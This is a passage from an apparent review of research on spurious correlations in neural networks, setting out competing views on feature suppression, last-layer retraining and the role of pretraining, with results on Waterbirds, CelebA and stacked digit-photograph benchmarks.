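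Correlation strength matters because mismatched examples keep producing a training signal for the core feature. Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match. Liu and colleagues tested a version with none, and worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 64.9% to 46.4%. Last-layer retraining fell from 89.7% to 48.2%, presumably because it no longer had mismatched images to learn from. Even then, standard training stayed well above the 0% that a background-only classifier would score, whereas the networks trained on digits and photographs ignored the photographs almost completely.

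On constructed data, too, two cues that predict the label perfectly can affect a network differently. Mitchell and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on digits with the answer encoded in the corner of each image, and it still correctly classified 85% of ordinary digits, which lacked the code. When color indicated the answer just as reliably, accuracy on ordinary digits was 21%.

If the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, as it may be in CelebA, simplicity bias cannot explain low worst-group accuracy. When a dataset has several spurious features, a network can stop relying on one and keep using another. The combined effect can be large. For standard training on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car, Mitchell and colleagues list 97.6% average accuracy and 28.4% worst-group accuracy.

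Finally, worst-group accuracy reflects only how much a network relies on a feature, not whether it represents that feature. A network that misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land may no longer represent the bird's shape, or may represent it but give it too little weight. Both cases can produce the same score.

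## The view that natural training fails in the same way

On this view, the conditions that cause feature suppression in synthetic images, such as a digit stacked on a car, are also common in natural data: two features predict the label, the network extracts one more readily, and training does little to make it learn the other. If so, the failure is always present to some degree, and constructed datasets only make it visible.

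### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest theory of this view. It separates a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is how readily a model extracts and uses the feature. For example, a background covers more pixels than a bird, so it may be more available even when it predicts the label less well.

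Each example in their constructed data starts as two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The sign of the number predicts the class, and the feature's predictivity is

$$\rho = \Phi(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(\mu)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $\mu$. The larger $\mu$ is, the better the feature separates the classes. The researchers then multiplied each number by an amplification factor $a$, spread it across 100 inputs in a random direction, and added the two results together. A larger $a$ makes the feature more prominent in the input but no more informative.

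To measure how far a network departs from good statistical practice, they showed it a grid of $n$ combinations of the spurious value $s$ and the core value $c$. With the network's answers $\hat{y}$ written as +1 or −1, the measure is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(s_i)\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(c_i)\Big|\right).$$

A network that uses only the spurious feature scores +1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. An ideal classifier may also use the spurious feature to some extent, so the shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's score. A positive value means that the network uses the spurious feature more than the ideal classifier does.

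When both features were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network preferred the more available one. When the spurious feature was amplified enough, the network preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear activation functions than in linear ones. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, so the effect does not require the cross-entropy loss assumed in the theory of gradient starvation.

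They also proved a result for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the spurious feature when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c ,$$

where the subscripts stand for spurious and core. Availability and class separation simply multiply, and the feature with the larger product wins. A linear network has no such preference.

If the core feature is 90% predictive and the spurious one 70%, their separations are 1.282 and 0.524, so the spurious feature overtakes the core one when it is more than 1.282/0.524, or about 2.4 times, as available. This threshold falls to 1.5 times if the spurious feature is 80% predictive and rises to about 5 times if it is 60% predictive.

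These ratios are only a rough guide. The proof assumes that examples cluster tightly around their class average, which isn't true of a feature that is wrong 30% of the time. The difference in sensitivity also first appears in the ninth derivative of the analyzed quantity, so the theory predicts the direction of the preference but gives little indication of its strength. As predictivity approaches 100%, $\mu$ grows without limit, so under this formula no fixed advantage in availability could outweigh a perfect core feature.

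Hermann and colleagues found similar results in a simple image experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on images of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. When the colors were equally predictive, enlarging the circle increased the network's bias toward it. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased toward it even if its color was less predictive than the square's.

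### Waterbirds and CelebA as if they were constructed data

For Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues drew training sets of 1,200 images in which the bird was always 99% predictive and the background's predictivity varied. They tested the networks on images where the background matched the bird and on images where it did not. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the matching images and fell steeply on the mismatched ones. An optimal classifier would have been far less sensitive to the change. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird.

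The optimal classifier depends on how predictive the features are, not on how hard the bird is to recognize. Suppose the bird is 99% predictive and the background 95%, they suggest different labels, and their errors are independent. The bird gives odds of 99 to 1 for its label, and the background gives 19 to 1 for the other, so the best guess follows the bird. But a network trained from scratch on 1,200 images may identify the type of bird only 80% of the time. Its odds for the bird's label are then only about 4 to 1, so it does better to follow the background. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor bird recognition rather than neglect of a feature the network has learned.

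The CelebA experiment showed the same pattern but is weaker evidence. The core feature was the dataset's "Attractive" label, and the other feature was "Smiling". The "Attractive" label records an annotator's opinion, which a smile may well have influenced, so it is hard to call a network's use of the smile a mistake.

More persuasive are the experiments in which the researchers changed the availability of the background directly. They enlarged the bird, removed up to eight of the nine squares of a grid laid over the background, turned the background gray, blurred it, or added noise to it. Each kind of change involved at least 500 training runs. Networks classified mismatched birds more accurately when the bird was larger and when the background had missing squares or no color. Blurring and noise also increased reliance on the bird. The background predicted the label just as well after these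 changes, so predictivity cannot explain the difference. (Enlarging the bird is the least clean of the changes, because it also makes the bird easier to see.)

Hermann and colleagues repeated these tests with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They froze the network and trained only a new output layer. Changes to the background still shifted what the model relied on, though pretraining helped. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the other networks were smaller ResNet-18s with all layers trainable.

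### A perfect core feature does not prevent the failure

In most natural tasks, the core feature predicts the label better than the spurious one. A person can tell a gull from a sparrow on any background, and a few training images always break the correlation between bird and background. A standard explanation for why models rely on spurious features, that they add information about the label, does not apply in such cases. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why standard training still relies on the spurious feature.

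One experiment used a task simple enough for a linear model. Of the 300 inputs, one equals the label exactly, a second is ten times larger but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 are noise. The model was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data where the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100% and training loss was close to zero, but test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

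The explanation is that when a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss is known to move toward the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a set margin. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the perfect input but only 0.1 on the larger, spurious input. Relying on the spurious input misclassifies about 100 examples, but the model can memorize these from their noise. With enough noise inputs, memorizing a few exceptions adds less to the total weight than relying on the perfect input would. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens when the exceptions are few enough and the spurious input is large enough, even in models with fewer weights than training examples.

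Networks trained on Waterbirds fail in a very similar way. Sagawa and colleagues' network fitted every training image of a waterbird on land but misclassified many new ones, so it had evidently memorized exceptions too. Shah and colleagues' networks behaved similarly with their blurred linear feature. This shared memorization is probably the best argument that constructed and natural failures have the same cause, because it explains how a network can fit every counterexample without learning the rule.

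This cause differs from those proposed in 2020, however. Both informative inputs in this task are linear, so neither is simpler. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later. They also show that an assumption behind the theory in *Gradient Starvation* does not hold in their task, although the paper's remedy still works. A remedy's success on natural data therefore does not necessarily confirm the theory that inspired it.

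### The same narrowing on pretrained features

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, applied the same test to constructed and more natural images. They used a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers. They then looked for a few directions in this 2,048-dimensional space that determined the small network's answers.

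To check a set of directions, they combined one image's values along those directions with another image's values along all the other directions. If the network uses only the chosen directions, it should give the same answer as it does for the first image. Finally, they removed the chosen directions and trained a second network on what was left.

| Dataset | Directions used | Accuracy | Accuracy with all other directions swapped | Accuracy with the used directions swapped | Second network |
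|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits joined to photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |

The 62.5% for Waterbirds is about chance level, given that 77% of the birds are landbirds. On all three datasets, the small network depended on at most ten of the 2,048 directions. The unused directions contained enough information for a second network to be nearly as accurate on two datasets and somewhat less accurate on the third. The second network also made partly different mistakes, and averaging the two networks made predictions more robust to random noise.

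However, a network that depends on only a few directions can still use several features. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, which can combine the bird's shape, its color and the background. Morwani and colleagues did not identify what the directions represent. Their Waterbirds accuracies also use the training-set weighting, under which a background-only classifier does even better, so both of their networks could have relied heavily on the background. The experiment is good evidence that training on pretrained features leaves useful information unused, but it doesn't show that this information is the harder feature.

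### Whether the remedies carry over

If natural and constructed failures have the same cause, a method that corrects one should help with the other. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, seems to pass this test easily. On CelebA hair color, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%.

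Most of that gain is available without the penalty. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of standard training and used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop. This gave 72.8% on CelebA, and spectral decoupling added 8.6 points. They also tested three other losses that discourage large margins, with similar results. They argue that a network relying on a spurious feature has larger margins on examples that fit the correlation than on the exceptions, so a loss that favors equal margins discourages this reliance. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including for CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious feature is mentions of demographic groups.

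| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, tuned with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Standard training, tuned without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned without group labels | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

An improvement of 7 to 13 points on three quite different datasets is a success for a method derived from theory and toy data. But each figure averages only two training runs, and the tuned CelebA baseline varied by more than nine points. Both groups of researchers also tuned the penalty separately for each class. Blond hair, waterbirds and toxic comments are all minority classes, so some of the improvement may come from correcting the class imbalance rather than from reducing reliance on a spurious feature.

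*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduces a method, the feature sieve, that targets the easy feature more directly. It attaches a small auxiliary network to a middle layer of the main network and trains it to predict the label from that layer's output. At intervals, it freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the main network's early layers until the auxiliary network predicts no better than chance. This should erase features that are available early and leave the later layers to learn others.

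| Test | Standard training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, color randomized | 57.0% | 99.5% |
| Digits joined to photographs, digits randomized | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| BAR (human actions in unfamiliar settings) | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| CelebA, images that break the correlation | 52.5% | 88.0% |
| NICO (animals, some in new settings) | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ImageNet models misclassify) | 24.9% | 40.0% |

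The sieve's gains on natural photographs are large, and much larger than its gain on digits joined to photographs, the dataset that best represents the original problem. The gain on that dataset was within the variation between runs. The networks for the natural datasets started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have had good features for the objects, and the sieve may only have had to stop the easy feature from dominating.

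Comparisons in the same paper support this reading. On BAR, self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) followed by standard training reached 60.9%, most of the way from 35.3% to the sieve's 65.8%. On ImageNet-A it reached 34.2%. Changing the pretraining therefore produced much of the sieve's improvement. For CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy also chose the sieve's settings by average accuracy over the groups, which requires group labels for the validation images.

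Recent attempts to extend remedies beyond constructed data have had less success. In 2026, Yunis made networks learn the photographs by blocking the strongest weight directions of earlier networks, but this method failed on larger image classification tasks. Combining several networks trained this way worked no better on shifted data than combining networks trained independently. A related method, which penalizes networks for treating the same pairs of images as similar, did improve on independent training for images, but no version that Yunis tried did so for language modeling.

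*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a different approach, learning new activation functions for each task. On digits joined to photographs, one learned function made a network rely more on the photographs, but with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. On four ordinary image classification datasets, learned functions were barely better than ReLU. The researchers conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to optimal for such tasks, and they do not claim a remedy for natural shifts in the data.

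A remedy's success on constructed data is a poor predictor of its success elsewhere. The feature sieve barely helped with digits joined to photographs but helped greatly on CelebA, while Yunis's blocking method showed the opposite pattern. These results fit several related failures better than a single mechanism that varies only in strength.

### Reliance without proof of loss

The main objection to the view is that nearly all of this evidence, from mismatched test images to swapped directions, concerns reliance rather than feature suppression. In the pretrained experiments of Hermann and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues, the representation was frozen, so training could not remove features from it. The high accuracy of Morwani and colleagues' second network is evidence that useful information survives. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the perfect feature is one of the inputs,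 and the model gives it too little weight. Natural failures could therefore be milder than the constructed ones, and refitting the last layer might repair them.

Supporters of the view can reply that a frozen network is the wrong place to look for the loss of a feature. When researchers trained whole networks on constructed data and then probed them, reliance and decodability often changed together, as Hermann and Lampinen found with their strings of ones and zeros. Tiwari and Shenoy found a similar pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on digits joined to photographs. A probe could partly decode the photograph's class from earlier layers, but the information faded in later ones. In a network trained to classify hair color in CelebA, they found that gender was easier to decode than hair color. With the sieve, gender became harder to decode, especially in the upper layers, and hair color became easier.

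Of the results here, the CelebA result comes closest to showing suppression in natural photographs, but it does not establish it. Tiwari and Shenoy did not report how decodable hair color was before fine-tuning, so its decodability may have increased during training, but by less than that of gender. They also trained the probes on ordinary validation images, in which hair color and gender are correlated, so a probe for one feature could have partly used the other. A direct test would measure the core feature before and after fine-tuning, with probes trained on images in which the two features are uncorrelated.

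## The view that networks learn the hard feature but underweight it

Researchers can reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature by replacing its final layer with a probe fitted on images in which the core and spurious features are unrelated. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with networks that performed badly on mismatched images, and most of the errors disappeared. They concluded that standard training often teaches a network the core feature well, even when the network relies heavily on a spurious one. On this view, the errors occur because the final layer gives the core feature too little weight relative to the spurious one.

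### How last-layer retraining works

A ResNet-50 consists of a long stack of layers that turns an image into 2,048 numbers, followed by one linear layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Last-layer retraining keeps the stack and replaces the linear layer:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the ordinary, unbalanced training data.
2. Assemble a small dataset in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. For Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of images from all four combinations of bird and background.
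3. Run these images through the frozen stack and record the 2,048 numbers for each.
4. Discard the old linear layer and fit a new one to the recorded numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

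As a simplified example, suppose one of the numbers is +2 for a waterbird and −2 for a landbird, another is +3 for a water background and −3 for a land background, and the old final layer adds them. A waterbird on water scores +5, but a waterbird on land scores −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a plain gray background that contributes nothing, the same bird scores +2 and is classified correctly. In balanced data the second number does not help, so the refit gives it a weight near zero, and the waterbird on land now scores about +2 as well.

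The refit can only reweight numbers that the stack already produces. If it classifies new mismatched images well, those numbers must already contain information about the bird that a linear classifier can use.

Real networks resemble the example fairly closely. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. On constructed data, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that the refit improved results by greatly reducing the weight on neurons for the spurious feature relative to the weight on neurons for the core feature.

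### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. With its original final layer, they then tested each network on normal images and on images of the same birds on a plain gray background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
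|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, and it misclassified most of one mismatched group. When the background was removed, it recognized birds almost as well as a network trained only on images without backgrounds. Because this test did not refit the final layer, it shows not only that the bird could be decoded from the network's features, but also that the original final layer used it, although a conflicting background could outweigh it.

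The network in the last row was trained only on gray backgrounds and could not have learned the correlation, yet it scored 75.2% on normal images, about the same as the network trained at 95%. Some errors on normal images may therefore come from unfamiliar clutter around the bird. The 95.5% in the same row is well above the 85.6% that Liu and colleagues reported for a network trained and tested without backgrounds, so the best achievable score depends on the training settings.

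Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird became the spurious feature. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. With perfect correlation, the two tasks have the same training images and labels, so the network's answer on a mismatched image matches either the bird or the background. If the separate training runs produced similar networks, the worst-group figures from the two tasks imply that the answer matched the bird in about 38% of one mismatched group and 64% of the other. Neither feature clearly dominates for a pretrained network on Waterbirds, whereas digits determined almost every answer in the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. This makes Waterbirds weaker evidence about hard features than the table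 suggests.

The refit raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on standard Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result, with an increase from 72.9% to 92.6%.

### Digits and photographs at 100%, 99% and 95%

For a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues returned to stacked images and trained networks from random weights. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed one item from a pair that is harder to tell apart, either a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top digit matched the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

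At 100%, worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 0% for all three pairs, as expected from the results of Shah and colleagues. Replacing the top half with black, the equivalent of the gray background, is not a neutral test here, because a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and the network may classify a black half as a 1. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also refitted the final layer on balanced images and measured how well it could classify the bottom half.

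As a baseline, they trained a network on the top digits alone, then refitted its final layer on the full stacked images. They needed this comparison because features learned for one kind of image often help with another.

| Bottom half | Network trained on top digits only | Trained with 100% correlation | Trained with 99% or 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% | Close to the optimum |
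| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the baseline | Close to the optimum |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the baseline | Close to the optimum |

The optimum is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on bottom halves alone. At 99% and 95% correlation, the refit came close to this optimum even for cars and trucks, the pair used in Shah and colleagues' best-known dataset. Those networks had learned the hard feature, and the digit-only baseline cannot account for the refit's accuracy.

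At 100%, the hard feature was highly decodable for the first two pairs, but only the result for 7 and 9 clearly shows that the network learned it from the stacked images. The difference between coats and dresses was no easier to decode than it was from a network that had not been trained on clothes. The difference between cars and trucks was barely decodable, in line with the 65.1% that Yunis later measured in a different network. This kind of failure fits the theory in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, which predicts that a network effectively forgets other features if simple ones are enough to classify the training set perfectly.

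Kirichenko and colleagues write that their results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who tested stacked images only at 100% correlation and measured accuracy rather than decodability. In their view, the hard feature is decodable if the correlation is below 100% or if the difference in difficulty is smaller than between digits and cars. They also accept that Hermann and Lampinen constructed cases of real suppression, but argue that such cases are not typical of practical problems.

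The first condition may not hold everywhere. Shah and colleagues' networks did not use the slab features even when the blurred linear feature was only 95% predictive. Nobody probed those networks, so the slabs might have been decodable. It could also matter that the blurred feature was uninformative for some examples, whereas a mismatched digit points to the wrong answer and so gives the network a stronger training signal to learn something else.

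Decodability also need not change abruptly when the correlation reaches 100%. In a five-class task with colored digits, a small network trained from scratch scored 0% on the worst group when color agreed with the label in 99.5% or 100% of the images. The refit raised this to 80.4% and 77.3%, respectively. At 95% correlation, accuracy after the refit was 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. The digits were therefore still partly decodable at the two strongest correlations, but less so than at 95%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the network's initial random filters, since these digits are easy to tell apart.

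### Standard training compared with group-robust training

If standard training suppresses the core feature, a method such as group DRO, which penalizes errors on mismatched images throughout training, should produce a better representation. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by refitting the final layer of networks trained each way. Before the refit, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the refit, it was 91.1% with standard training and 90% with group DRO.

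Izmailov and colleagues published rounded results that show the same pattern on natural photographs and text. In MultiNLI, models predict whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Standard training | Standard, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
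| CelebA | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

After the refit, group DRO's advantage shrinks from as much as 47 points to at most two. The refit also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their final layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO seems to work mainly by giving better weights to features that standard training learns equally well.

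These group DRO results depend on stopping training early. With longer training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 68%, but a refit brought it back to 88%. Stronger weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. It lowered worst-group accuracy under standard training from 74.9% to 24.1%, but lowered the refitted score only from 92.9% to 88.0%. Reliance on the background therefore changed greatly while the bird stayed almost equally decodable. By contrast, reliance and decodability changed together in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of ones and zeros.

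### Whether the refit data teach the feature

Balanced data contains information that standard training lacked, so the network might have learned the core feature during the refit. Two controls make this unlikely for Waterbirds. First, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the balanced images alone, and its worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. (On CelebA, which has far more images, the same procedure reached 77.8%.) Second, retraining more of the fine-tuned network did not help. On Waterbirds, refitting the last two layers gave the same 93.1% as refitting only the last layer, and refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7%.

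The balanced data provide essential evidence about which feature to trust. Earlier work had reported that the refit helps even when its data are as unbalanced as the training set, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that this effect largely disappears under controlled conditions. They varied the mismatched groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the matched ones, separately for training and for the refit. The refit clearly outperformed standard training only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Some methods that need no group labels still help, which Hill and colleagues attribute to hidden balancing, for example by giving more weight to images that the network gets wrong.

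A representation may therefore contain the core feature but nothing that marks it as core. Someone who doesn't know about the spurious correlation, or has no examples that break it, cannot use the refit to correct the network.

The mismatched images matter much more for the refit than for learning the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues removed all of them from the training set, saved them, and used them only to refit the final layer:

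| Dataset | Standard training without mismatched examples | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA (no blond men) | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The low score of last-layer retraining on Liu and colleagues' version of Waterbirds without mismatched birds therefore probably does not mean that the network failed to represent the birds.

Saving the images for the refit even worked better than using them for both training and refitting. On CelebA, accuracy was 89.0% when the network was trained without any images of blond men before the refit, compared with 80.7% when the same images were used for both. Once a network has fitted an image, it represents that image differently from a new one, so a final layer refitted on training images may not work well on new ones.

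### What the pretrained weights contribute

The networks in the last two tables all started from pretrained weights, which may already have contained the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three kinds of network to separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of training on the benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the refit.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
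|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Trained on the benchmark from random weights | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, refit only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features came from pretraining. A network that had never trained on the dataset reached 88.7% from the refit alone, while one that started from random weights reached only 53.9%. Izmailov and colleagues repeated this control, compared many other pretrained models, and advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

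The low score from random weights does not prove suppression, however, because 4,795 images may be too few to learn about birds. For comparison, Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on six datasets and measured accuracy on test images that break the correlation. This measure is more lenient than worst-group accuracy because it pools the mismatched groups.

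| Dataset | Standard training | Refitted final layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Digits above photographs | 67.5% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| SpuCo Animals (four classes) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% |

Group DRO did not do much better than the refit on any of the datasets, and it did worse on two. Waterbirds without pretraining therefore seems to be hard mostly because the dataset is small, which limits every method. Suppression could still explain group DRO's lead of a few points on Waterbirds and the stacked images. The pattern that Izmailov and colleagues found thus largely holds without pretraining when the correlation is imperfect.

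CelebA provides the better evidence that training itself can teach the core feature, hair color. The refit reached 85.0% after training from random weights, and fine-tuning a pretrained network raised its refitted score from 73.1% to 88.3%. Izmailov and colleagues also found that gender, the spurious feature, often became less decodable during fine-tuning. These changes are the opposite of suppression, and they were found using balanced probes and a measurement before training, both of which Tiwari and Shenoy's experiment lacked. But hair color may be easier to learn than gender, so these results provide little evidence about whether networks learn hard features.

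Fine-tuning can also damage a core feature that the pretrained network already represents. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, refitted the final layers of pretrained networks before and after fine-tuning, and added noise by flipping some labels. On unmodified Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy after refitting by 1.8 points. It lowered that accuracy when 6% of the labels were flipped, and the loss was 5.5 points at 10%. On digits joined to photographs, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on how noisy each feature was.

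Label noise alone can harm a representation, but it does not fully explain these losses, because at a fixed level of noise in the photographs, fine-tuning did more harm when the digits were more reliable. This fits suppression, and it happened in pretrained networks. Ye and colleagues explain it with a theory in which networks learn the core feature well only if it is less noisy than the spurious one. In standard Waterbirds, the bird's label is nominally perfect and the background is wrong 5% of the time, which favors learning the bird. Natural datasets with less careful labels may favor the core feature less.

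### What the refit leaves behind

A refitted network can score well on the worst group and still rely on the spurious feature. Chew and Wang measured this reliance directly on images that joined a digit to a photograph, with a 95% correlation between the two. They replaced one half of each image at a time with the matching half of another and recorded how much the network's output changed. After standard training, the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the change. The refit raised this to 81.6%, well below the 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation.

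Chew and Wang traced the problem to the averaging step just before the final layer. A convolutional network produces a grid of values for each feature, and this step averages over the grid. The same feature may respond to both the digit at the top of the image and the photograph at the bottom. Averaging mixes the two responses into one number, and a new final layer cannot separate them. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns which positions to use, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The frozen layers had therefore kept much of the information about the two halves separate, and last-layer retraining underestimated what the network represented. The module gave no clear advantage on colored digits, where the two features occupy the same place.

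Le and colleagues found similar mixing in skin photographs. The task was to tell malignant from benign lesions, and colored patches appeared in almost half of the benign training images but in none of the malignant ones. The refit raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Although the refit set 96% of the final weights to zero, some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one.

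The group accuracies also suggest that patches still affected the network's predictions. After the refit, it was more accurate on lesions with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 points for malignant ones. This may be because Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the missing group. If the network could distinguish pasted patches from real ones, the balanced data would have contained a new spurious feature.

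Refitting the final layer only partly corrects the preference of ImageNet models for texture over shape. When shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows shape in 21.4% of images. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting its final layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. Either the standard network represents shape less well than texture, or it mixes the two in a way that a linear layer cannot undo.

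Some information about the core feature might also be lost before the last layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* reports that last-layer retraining does not fully capture a network's ability to use core features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting the new classifier to features selected from all layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On a set of skin-lesion images, it rose by about two points, which was within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so for these pretrained networks, the earlier layers seem to add little useful information to what the last layer holds.

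## The view that pretraining decides which feature is easy

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues' refit worked far better on an ImageNet network never trained on the dataset than on one trained on it from random weights. For the same images, bird type was therefore nearly ready to use in the pretrained network but hard to learn from scratch.

The third view, which generalizes from cases like this, is that difficulty depends on both the feature and the weights from which training starts. In experiments with random starting weights, networks learned a handwritten digit faster than a photograph of a truck. Pretraining on a million photographs might leave that gap as it was, shrink it or reverse it. On this view, an easy feature can still suppress a hard one, but a ranking measured from random weights cannot be used to predict which feature will be suppressed in a pretrained network.

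Evidence for the view has to show that pretraining changes the order of features from easiest to hardest, since pretraining might help by making every feature easier and leave their order unchanged. It also has to show that the new order holds during fine-tuning, since the network might not follow that order once its weights start to change.

### Measuring extractability

A feature is more extractable from a pretrained representation when a classifier needs less data or a shorter description to learn it. Two features can be equally decodable even if one takes far more examples to learn.

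The usual measure is a description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of inputs that they already have, where each label records whether the feature is present. The sender divides the examples into $B$ blocks and sends the first block of $n_1$ labels without a model, at one bit each. Both sides then train the same classifier on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

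$$\text{description length} = n_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } i+1} -\log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j).$$

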